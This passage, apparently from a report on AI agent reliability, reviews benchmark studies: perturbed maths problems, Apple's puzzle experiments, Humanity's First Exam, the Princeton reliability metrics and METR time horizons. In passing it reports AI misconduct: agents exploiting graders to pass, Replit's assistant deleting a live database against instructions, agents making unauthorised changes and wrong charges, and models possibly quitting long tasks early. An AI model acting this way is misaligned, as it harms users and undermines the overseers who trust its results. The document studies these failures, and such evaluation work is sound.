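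The group also made some questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A second version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24, and a third adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings it to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, by more each time. This is a useful warning for anyone with long invoices to process, but it is weak evidence about reasoning, because each clause also adds steps to the calculation.

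The most striking result came from adding details that didn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. Both o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such details lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini by more than 65%, and o1-preview, among the strongest models then available, also became much less accurate. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question first generally didn't help.

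A pupil might make the same mistake, because the numbers in a school problem usually matter. But the habit could cause trouble in office work, where most documents contain numbers that are irrelevant to the question. A good test would also include problems in which the extra detail matters. If five kiwis had rotted and Oliver had thrown them away, 185 would be right, and a model trained to ignore side remarks would get the problem wrong.

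GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, scored almost the same when the names and numbers changed, so not every model was sensitive to this kind of variation.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a larger effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Surface changes to the questions lowered six models' accuracy by 7.0 points on average. The paper attributes this to familiarity, as it classed 13.8% of the questions as contaminated. But accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, while contamination was above average in science and technical subjects, at 18.1%. A small change of wording in a legal question can change the answer or make it harder to find, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop.

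### Apple's puzzles

Another Apple group made the tasks longer. On AIME, a yearly American school mathematics contest, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, noticed that models did worse on the 2025 problems than on those from 2024, although people had done better. They suspected that the models had seen the older problems in training. They therefore switched to four puzzles that they could enlarge one step at a time, with the rules in the prompt and a simulator to check every move:

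- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless her own agent is there.
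- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given layout, moving only the top block of a stack.

The group compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to about zero on the largest.

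Two findings suggested that the collapse reflected more than ordinary difficulty. Near the puzzle size where they began to fail, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although most were far below the token limit. And when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. The group concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

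A sudden collapse can also come from a small chance of error on each move. The simulator fails a solution if any move is wrong, so a model that gets each move right with probability q solves an n-disk Tower of Hanoi in the minimum 2^n − 1 moves with probability q^(2^n − 1). The table uses q = 99.9% and assumes that each move takes ten tokens to write.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake | Tokens to list the moves |
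|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | Under 0.1% | 81,910 |

Such a model has the correct method and still goes from near-certain success to near-certain failure over a range of seven disks. This would also explain why supplying the method didn't help. But a constant rate of slips would give about the same number of correct moves with ten disks as with 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves before its first mistake with ten disks, but went wrong within 50 with 12.

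### Replies to Apple

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Claude Opus mostly wrote, according to one of its authors, objected mainly that the models had hit limits on output length, that some puzzles had no solution, and that a list of moves is a poor test of whether a model understands a puzzle.

The table suggests that the token limit matters for the largest towers but not for the ones where the collapse began. A list of moves for 13 disks doesn't fit in 64,000 tokens, but a list for eight disks, where the models started to fail, takes about 4% of that, which leaves room to write every move several times while checking the work. The *Comment* also argues that models have some awareness of their limits. A model that expects a list to be very long may stop early or take a shortcut, which would fit the shrinking amounts of reasoning and the early mistake with 12 disks. Doing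 so would still be a failure to do what the user asked, but a different one from being unable to work out the moves.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, as the rules of River Crossing show. Any bank with agents on it must have at least as many agents as actors, or some actor will be without her own agent. So if there are agents on both banks, each bank must have equal numbers of agents and actors. A boat for three can move between two such positions only by carrying one actor and one agent. With six pairs, the first crossing that splits up the agents leaves at least three pairs on the starting bank. The return trip either undoes the split or leaves at least four pairs there. The next crossing can then take one pair, which restores the earlier split, or all the remaining agents, which is impossible because there are at least four of them and the boat has only three seats.

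Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat in River Crossing puzzles with more than three pairs, which made every puzzle with six or more pairs impossible. A model that correctly said so would have received a zero. But the impossible puzzles don't explain all the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves, though it could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31. The researchers suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have had little practice with them. If so, their success on the Tower of Hanoi depended partly on having seen it before.

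The third objection is the most useful for someone choosing an agent. The Tower of Hanoi can be solved recursively by moving all but the largest disk out of the way, moving the largest, and putting the others back on top. A program of a few lines can print every move correctly for any number of disks. Writing that program shows knowledge of the method, while listing 1,023 moves also requires accurate copying over a long output. The *Comment* recommends accepting several forms of answer to distinguish these abilities.

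The puzzle is a standard example in programming courses, though, so writing the program doesn't prove that the model worked out the method. Less familiar puzzles, such as the ARC-AGI-3 mazes for which GPT-6 Astra wrote its own programs, are a better test.

The rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026 also makes it hard to interpret the Apple result as a permanent limit on reasoning models. But the games don't require thousands of moves without a mistake, so progress on them is weak evidence about whether newer models would still make mistakes in a long list of moves. To test this, an evaluator could repeat the Apple experiment with only solvable puzzles, a larger token allowance, and separate scores for listing the moves and writing a program.

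### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that varies the details of its questions and runs them repeatedly. The questions are meant to be easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three close variants.

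*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes variants that change a question's wording, objects or layout but keep its logic. Each model answered every prompt six times without tools. The main score, family pass^4, requires four correct answers to each of the four prompts, or 16 in all. If the usual formula for six runs applies, a prompt with one wrong answer in six scores C(5,4)/C(6,4), or one third, so a single wrong answer can reduce a family's score by two-thirds.

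Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when at least one success was enough, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, so the press figures of 100% and 92.4% are right. Faisal gives its single-try score as 97.8%. On family pass^4, Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Google's benchmark ranked a competitor first, so the company probably didn't design the test to flatter its own models.

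Astra's mistakes were concentrated in a few families. A model with a 97.8% chance of getting each answer right would give 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time, compared with Astra's 92.4%. Astra got about 72 of its 3,264 answers wrong and lost about ten families' worth of marks. If those 72 mistakes had been spread evenly, they would have affected about half of the 136 families. This helps users, because they can learn which kinds of question to check.

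Other models were far less predictable. The lowest family pass^4 among the 18 models was 18.6%, although that model could solve at least 98.5% of the families at some point. The 18 include cheaper, faster models as well as the leading ones. A company that tests a leading model and then puts a cheaper one in its product may get mistakes that didn't appear in the trial.

Most of the remaining mistakes involved pictures. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, breaks this down, with 31% coming from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects. Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, so a wrong answer was at least about twice as likely on a prompt with a picture as on one without. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less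 with pictures than with text and symbols. An agent that can crop and enlarge an image might do better, but a test without tools can't measure that.

The exam is a poor guide to how often models generally fail on simple questions, because Google selected questions that models got wrong. It kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters also had to answer each original question correctly. Even so, the raters averaged only 90.8% on one attempt, below Astra's 97.8%. The raters' 90.8% isn't comparable with Astra's 92.4%, which requires 16 correct answers.

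### Do the weaknesses persist?

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* claims that leading models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months, but gives no figure. Google chose the questions using five models that were in use in May and June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This way of choosing questions would make newer models look better even if nothing had improved.

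Suppose every model, old or new, gets a certain kind of question wrong 2% of the time. Five old models with four tries each give 20 answers, and there is a 33% chance that at least one is wrong, so Google would keep about a third of these questions. The old models' answers to the kept questions would be wrong 6% of the time on average, because Google threw out the questions they had all got right. A new model would be wrong 2% of the time and would seem to have cut errors by two-thirds. Asking the old models again would remove that bias, but the exam would still favour a new model, because some questions are there for exposing a peculiar weakness of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 that a new model has no reason to share.

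Some progress is still very likely, because Epoch AI noted that simple lapses were already getting harder to find in May. By 2024, GPT-4o could handle changed names, though distracting clauses still misled o1-preview that year. By late 2026, most failures on Google's deliberately awkward questions involved vision. This suggests that weaknesses in reading and arithmetic have shrunk with each generation, while those in vision are proving more persistent. However, the three tests used different questions. Measuring how quickly each kind of weakness fades would require running a fixed set of question families on several generations of one company's models.

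The exam may soon become harder to use for this. Until 15 December, Google is offering prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and Rojas expects the winning entries to shape later versions. Adding these questions would lower the scores of today's models even though the models would be no worse. Comparing scores over time will require the original 544 prompts, 432 of which Google has kept private to prevent contamination.

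A company can build a small version of the exam from its own work. It could take ten jobs that its agent already does well and write three variants of each: one in different words, one with an irrelevant detail, and one in which a similar detail changes the right answer. Running the originals and the variants four times each takes 160 runs. At the prices measured on ShellBench, that would cost about $176 with GPT-6 Astra and $30 with GPT-6.1 Sol, not counting the time to check the results. Ten jobs are too few for a precise score, but enough to show which changes to a request the agent can't yet handle.

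## Compare reliability with accuracy across model generations

To see whether a weakness fades, an evaluator has to run several generations of models through the same tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). This is the full study behind the Princeton group's earlier article, and the group again concludes that reliability has improved much less than accuracy.

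Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues post the scores on a website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (2026). In late November 2026 it still listed the same 15 agents, so it had no results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### What the group ran

The study uses two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, open files and combine what it finds. An answer must match the official one exactly, and people typically get more than 90% right. The other benchmark is the airline section of τ-bench, cut to the 26 tasks without known grading errors. Each model went through six procedures:

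1. Run every task five times. The group set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it.
2. Rephrase the instructions. GPT-4o rewrote each one five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and endings such as "latest census pls".
3. Make tools fail. One call in five runs into a fault such as a timeout or a server error.
4. Change the format of the data. A departure time of 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and a field named flight_number becomes flightNumber.
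5. Ask the agent, after it finishes, how confident it is that it succeeded, from 0 to 100.
6. Have GPT-4o read the records of the runs for broken rules and judge how serious each breach was.

### Four dimensions

The results feed twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Consistency has three equal parts. One is outcome consistency, which the ShellBench results illustrated. Another compares the agent's path from run to run, both the mix of actions it takes and their order. The third covers time and cost:

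resource consistency = e^(−CV)

CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, so its resource use typically varied by about half its average between runs. That makes budgeting difficult even when the answers are right.

Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that passes 80% of tasks normally and 68% after rewording scores 0.85. The group calculates this ratio separately for rewording, faults and changed formats, then averages the three.

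Predictability is about whether an agent can tell when it will fail. Calibration sorts answers into bands by stated confidence and measures how far each band's confidence is from its success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in band b − average confidence in band b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, and N is the total. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident in the success. Guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score, which combines the two qualities, is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

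Suppose three agents each handle ten refunds and get seven right.

| Agent | Confidence in the 7 successes | Confidence in the 3 failures | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| B | 55% | 45% | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| C | 95% | 30% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't help a manager find the three bad refunds. A manager who checks everything agent B rates below 50% finds all three, even though B's percentages are far from its success rates. The study measures overall predictability only with the Brier score, on which A and B are almost equal. Anyone who wants to hand an agent's doubtful cases to a person should also look at discrimination.

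### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs that break a rule and the average severity of the breaches, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. On τ-bench, the rules cover unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks and cases where a customer talks the agent out of the airline's policy.

The overall reliability score is the average of the three dimensions other than safety. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average hides rare disasters. For example, an agent that scores 0.80 on each of the three but wipes a customer database once in 100 runs has a safety score of 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to 0.85.

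The safety score has a milder form of the same problem. An agent that commits a minor breach in one run out of ten scores 0.975, which is lower than the agent that wipes databases. A buyer should therefore ask how many severe breaches occurred and what they were. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live company database in 2025 despite instructions not to, and a good average over its other work would have done little to make up for the owner's loss.

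### Results by dimension

The tracker's leaderboards give readable names for few models, but its *Provider* page for Google and its pages for single agents have enough information to follow seven. The GAIA scores for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2 come from the *Benchmark* page for GAIA, where their entries were identified by matching accuracy.

| Model | Released | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
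|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.69 | 20.5% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.72 | 60.3% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

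Rabanser and colleagues describe the reliability gains as moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The table makes the GAIA gain look larger because it starts with Claude 3 Haiku, the least reliable of the 15 models there. Another agent, with only 25.7% accuracy, matches Gemini 3.1 Pro's reliability on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier, while the open web offers many more ways to go wrong.

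Consistency improved least. GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many GAIA questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but its consistency rose only from 0.59 to 0.61. On the same benchmark, it scored 0.71 for using a similar mix of actions each time and 0.53 for taking them in the same order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to do a task.

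Most models scored high on robustness to faults and changed formats, but the fault test is mild. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent sees an error. Only 2.1% of calls fail for good, so an agent that makes 20 calls has about a one-in-three chance of seeing even one of these errors. A high score is weak evidence of how an agent copes when a service stays down for an hour.

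Rewording the questions reduced success more. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.66 for robustness to rewording, GPT-5.2 0.73, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.88 and GPT-5.5 0.91. The loss is shrinking, but even the newer models lost roughly one success in ten. Some of the loss may come from flaws in the rewritten questions. The group removed stray formatting and very short versions but describes no human check, so GPT-4o may sometimes have dropped a detail in rewriting that GAIA's exact-match grading required.

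The group reports that calibration has clearly improved, and credits better training. On τ-bench, much of the gain could instead come from models that stayed equally confident and were right more often. This simpler explanation fits three of the models almost as well. An agent that always claims 90% confidence has a calibration score of 1 − |0.9 − accuracy|, which gives 0.31, 0.70 and 0.89 at the accuracy of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Their actual scores are 0.33, 0.73 and 0.89, as listed on the pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

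GAIA shows a real improvement in calibration. GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 with an accuracy of 33.2%, and a model that always claimed 90% confidence could not score that high at that accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 overcorrected and was consistently underconfident. The metric penalises underconfidence and overconfidence equally, although underconfidence wastes a reviewer's time and overconfidence lets mistakes through.

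Discrimination rose from 0.41 to 0.57 to 0.72 on τ-bench across the same three models, but on GAIA it rose from 0.73 to 0.80 and then fell to 0.76. Models have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not much better at identifying which GAIA questions they will get wrong.

Safety improved most visibly. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of runs, GPT-5.2 in 5% and GPT-5.5 in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the group has not yet checked against human reviewers.

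### How solid is the gap?

Even weak models score high on the reliability scale, which makes progress look slower. Claude 3 Haiku failed 83% of the time but averaged 0.69 for reliability over the two benchmarks. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed 20.0% of the time and averaged 0.85. Its failure rate is 76% lower than Haiku's, and its reliability score is 52% closer to perfect. Reliability has still improved less than accuracy on this comparison, but the gap is smaller than a chart of the raw scores suggests.

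Outcome consistency also hides progress because consistent failure and consistent success score the same. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both have an outcome consistency of 0.84 on GAIA, but Haiku can have answered at most 13% of the questions correctly every time, while Flash must have answered more than half correctly every time.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could. They note that agents may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, so the study may overestimate reliability. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so the group ran those at their default settings. Most of the older models therefore ran with less randomness than many of the newer ones, which probably makes the newer ones look less consistent.

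The τ-bench figures rest on very few tasks. The paper describes five runs per task, but the current scores fit three. For example, GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 passes out of 78, or three runs on each of 26 tasks. (A March copy of the tracker's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench does fit five.) With three runs, the outcome consistency scores imply mixed results on seven tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5. Two years of progress on this metric therefore amount to two fewer airline tasks with mixed results, a change that chance could easily produce or hide.

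The group also had to correct its formula for outcome consistency. The first version compared the variation between runs with the largest variation possible at that pass rate, but it used a variance estimate meant for inferring a wider population from a small sample. With five runs, this inflates the variance by 25%, so any task with mixed results exceeded the maximum and got a negative score, which was then set to 0. An agent that passed four of five runs therefore scored the same as one that passed two. The corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04.

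In an early article, Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Their tracker now gives a range of 55% to 87%. Part of the difference comes from correcting a mistake that four readers spotted, but the group also changed the models and the GAIA harness. The correction makes agents look more consistent than first reported, although the group finds that the trend over time still holds.

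Using one harness per benchmark is a more serious limitation. The group found that its GAIA harness stored the answer in a file the agent could open and failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a component was missing. It fixed both faults before the final runs. The group also accessed OpenAI's models through an older interface that doesn't carry private reasoning from one step to the next. This may have lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, since the same loss lowered scores on ARC-AGI-3.

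Other software can do much better on GAIA, where Steel.dev lists systems that combine several models and reach about 92% on the official leaderboard. A different harness has overturned results from Kapoor's group before. According to the group's *Insights* page, it published scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific work, in late 2025. A week later, in December, Kapoor declared the benchmark solved because the same model had done so well in Claude Code. Nobody has yet measured whether a better harness would raise reliability as much as accuracy.

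The overall reliability score also depends on how its components are weighted. GPT-5.5's reliability on GAIA is 0.07 higher than GPT-5.2's, but about four-fifths of that gain comes from robustness, mostly because GPT-5.2 coped unusually badly with faults. The gain is 0.02 if only consistency and predictability are counted. A company that uses an agent to brainstorm might drop consistency, since it wants different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues expect users to choose their own weights, so the separate scores are more useful than the total.

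### Will reliability follow from capability?

One argument is that reliability needs no separate attention because developers will get it by making models more capable. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent in its results and can safely claim complete confidence. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true at 100% accuracy and compare it to fairness, since a classifier that makes no errors can't make more of them for one group than another.

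They reply that current models are far from that point and that agents will probably stay far from it because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until then, they argue, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are.

The tracker's data support the objection less than they first seem to. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean that they rise in perfect step. But about three-quarters of the rise in reliability comes from predictability, and the Brier score tends to rise with accuracy even when an agent is no better at predicting its own mistakes. For an agent that always claims 90% confidence, the score is 0.19 + 0.8 × accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues intended their metrics not to improve automatically with accuracy, but the Brier score does. Consistency, which depends less on accuracy,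 correlates with it at only about 0.5.

Agents with similar accuracy also differ in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.2 answered 33.2% of questions correctly and scored 0.72 for reliability, while another agent answered 34.4% correctly and scored 0.79. When tools failed, GPT-5.2 lost many of its successes and the other agent lost none. This supports the group's reply, at least at low accuracy.

Results from newer models support both sides. On the Thinkingbox business tasks, GPT-6 Astra was far more consistent than Kimi K3 at almost the same pass rate, so a buyer could not have used accuracy alone to decide which one to leave unattended. Google's exam of easy questions is closer to the limit the objection describes. GPT-6.2 Astra was highly accurate there and much more consistent than it would have been if its mistakes had been spread evenly across the questions, though neither its accuracy nor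 its consistency was perfect.

Customer service scores are further below the maximum. On 20 November 2026, the best score on the airline tasks of the successor to *τ-bench* was 80.0% in runs by OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models. These runs are weak evidence of what the newest models can do, because OpenRouter designed them to compare the companies that serve each model, and the top scorer, GPT-5.1, is a 2025 model.

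A sharper test would compare an older, larger model with a newer, smaller one that has the same accuracy on the same tasks. If reliability depends only on capability, the two should be equally consistent and equally good at spotting their own failures. If the newer one does better, developers have found ways to improve reliability directly. The group's code is public, so others could run this comparison with the models released since May.

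## Lengthen the task

An agent that reliably changes flight bookings may still fail at a job that takes a person a whole day, because a longer job has more points at which one mistake can spoil the rest. METR measures this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length is the time a skilled person needs, so it measures difficulty. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. A set of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault.

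### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. Time people on each task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. If METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.
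2. Run the agent. It tries each task six times on its own, up to a limit on tokens and time, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Software and human reviewers then look for runs that passed by exploiting the grader.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The logarithm makes going from 10 minutes to 20 the same size of step as going from 10 hours to 20.
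4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

A note that METR (2026) published in March gives the formula for the curve, which simplifies to

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging it gives the horizon at any success rate p:

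p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, which leaves h. At 80% the bracket equals a quarter, so a model with β = 1 passes 80% of tasks that are a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, while a model with β = 0.5 does so only on tasks a sixteenth as long. METR fits h and β separately for each model. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so 16 variants of one job count as much as four unrelated jobs.

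### The series and its doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with version 1.1, which has 228, and measured 14 models again. The table shows some of the 50% horizons.

| Model | Released | Original suite | Version 1.1, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
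| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. This figure uses the oldest models' scores from the original suite because METR had not rerun them. Measured since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days on the new suite and 165 on the old one. Since 2024, it is 89 days on the new suite and 109 on the old one. A horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

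Part of the faster growth came from changing the tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

In March, METR removed a penalty on steep curves that it had mistakenly included in its curve-fitting software. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow. Because strong models pass most of the tasks in the suite, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which made their 50% horizons too long. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' less. The table and doubling times above predate it. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut equals about one month of progress, so the trend holds, with a slightly longer doubling time.

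After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In a progress report for the same month, METR (2026) described even the new suite as nearly saturated. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% and at 80%

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. GPT-5, released earlier, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The 50% horizon more than doubled between the two releases, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. The new record would have made little difference to someone who needed half-hour tasks done correctly four times out of five.

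To see how large the gap is, compare it with the half-life model, which the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes as the simplest starting assumption and had proposed himself in 2025. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Success then halves with each extra 50% horizon:

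P = 2^(−t / h)

For an 80% success rate, the half-life model predicts t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322 × 289 minutes = 93 minutes. The measured 27 minutes is less than a third of that. The next table compares the half-life model with METR's curve for Opus 4.5, whose slope is β = 0.585 on these figures.

| Task length | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
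| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and better on long ones, so a long task in the suite can't be just a series of short ones with independent risks. A task of 4 hours 49 minutes contains almost 11 stretches of 27 minutes. An agent with an 80% chance of getting through each stretch would finish all of them only 9% of the time, but on METR's curve Opus 4.5 succeeds at 50% of tasks that long.

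One explanation is that agents are most likely to fail early in a task and less likely to fail once they have got going. Ord adopted this view in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data found that the failure rate fell during a task for every model tested. The reanalysis used a shape parameter that equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is lower when the rate falls. The parameter was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people, so people who get through the start of a task are less likely than agents to fail later.

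However, METR records only whether a run passed, so the falling failure rate during a run is inferred from tasks of different lengths. The same pattern would appear if some tasks suited the agent and others didn't, and METR's figures for GPT-5 suggest this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third of them on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures come early, a user should check the first stretch of work and then leave the agent alone. If they cluster in certain tasks, the user should find out which kinds of task the agent can't do, and an early check may not help.

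The 27-minute figure may also be less reliable than it looks. Failing a few tasks that a model should find trivial makes METR's curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with passes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. METR also found that giving all models the same slope predicted their results on unseen tasks better than giving each its own, so much of the difference in slope between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 could be noise. Ord had expected that difference to make Opus 4.5 look more like a person in the reanalysis and was puzzled that it didn't.

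A single slope gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes at 50% and about 1 hour 35 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would give about 2 hours 40 minutes at 80%, and Opus 4.6's own slope gives about 70 minutes, so using a single slope narrows the gap without closing it. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes comes from the older suite, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 80% horizon grew after the pause between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

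### Criticisms and METR's replies

The result for the strongest models depends on a handful of long tasks. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and none over 30 hours. The March note estimates that the choice of tasks can often move a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine-learning research jobs. Opus 4.6 passed one of these five every time, while Opus 4.5 had never passed it.

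METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the tasks from a leak, which would have explained the jump, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The model also did well on similar optimisation work elsewhere. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can swing the whole estimate.

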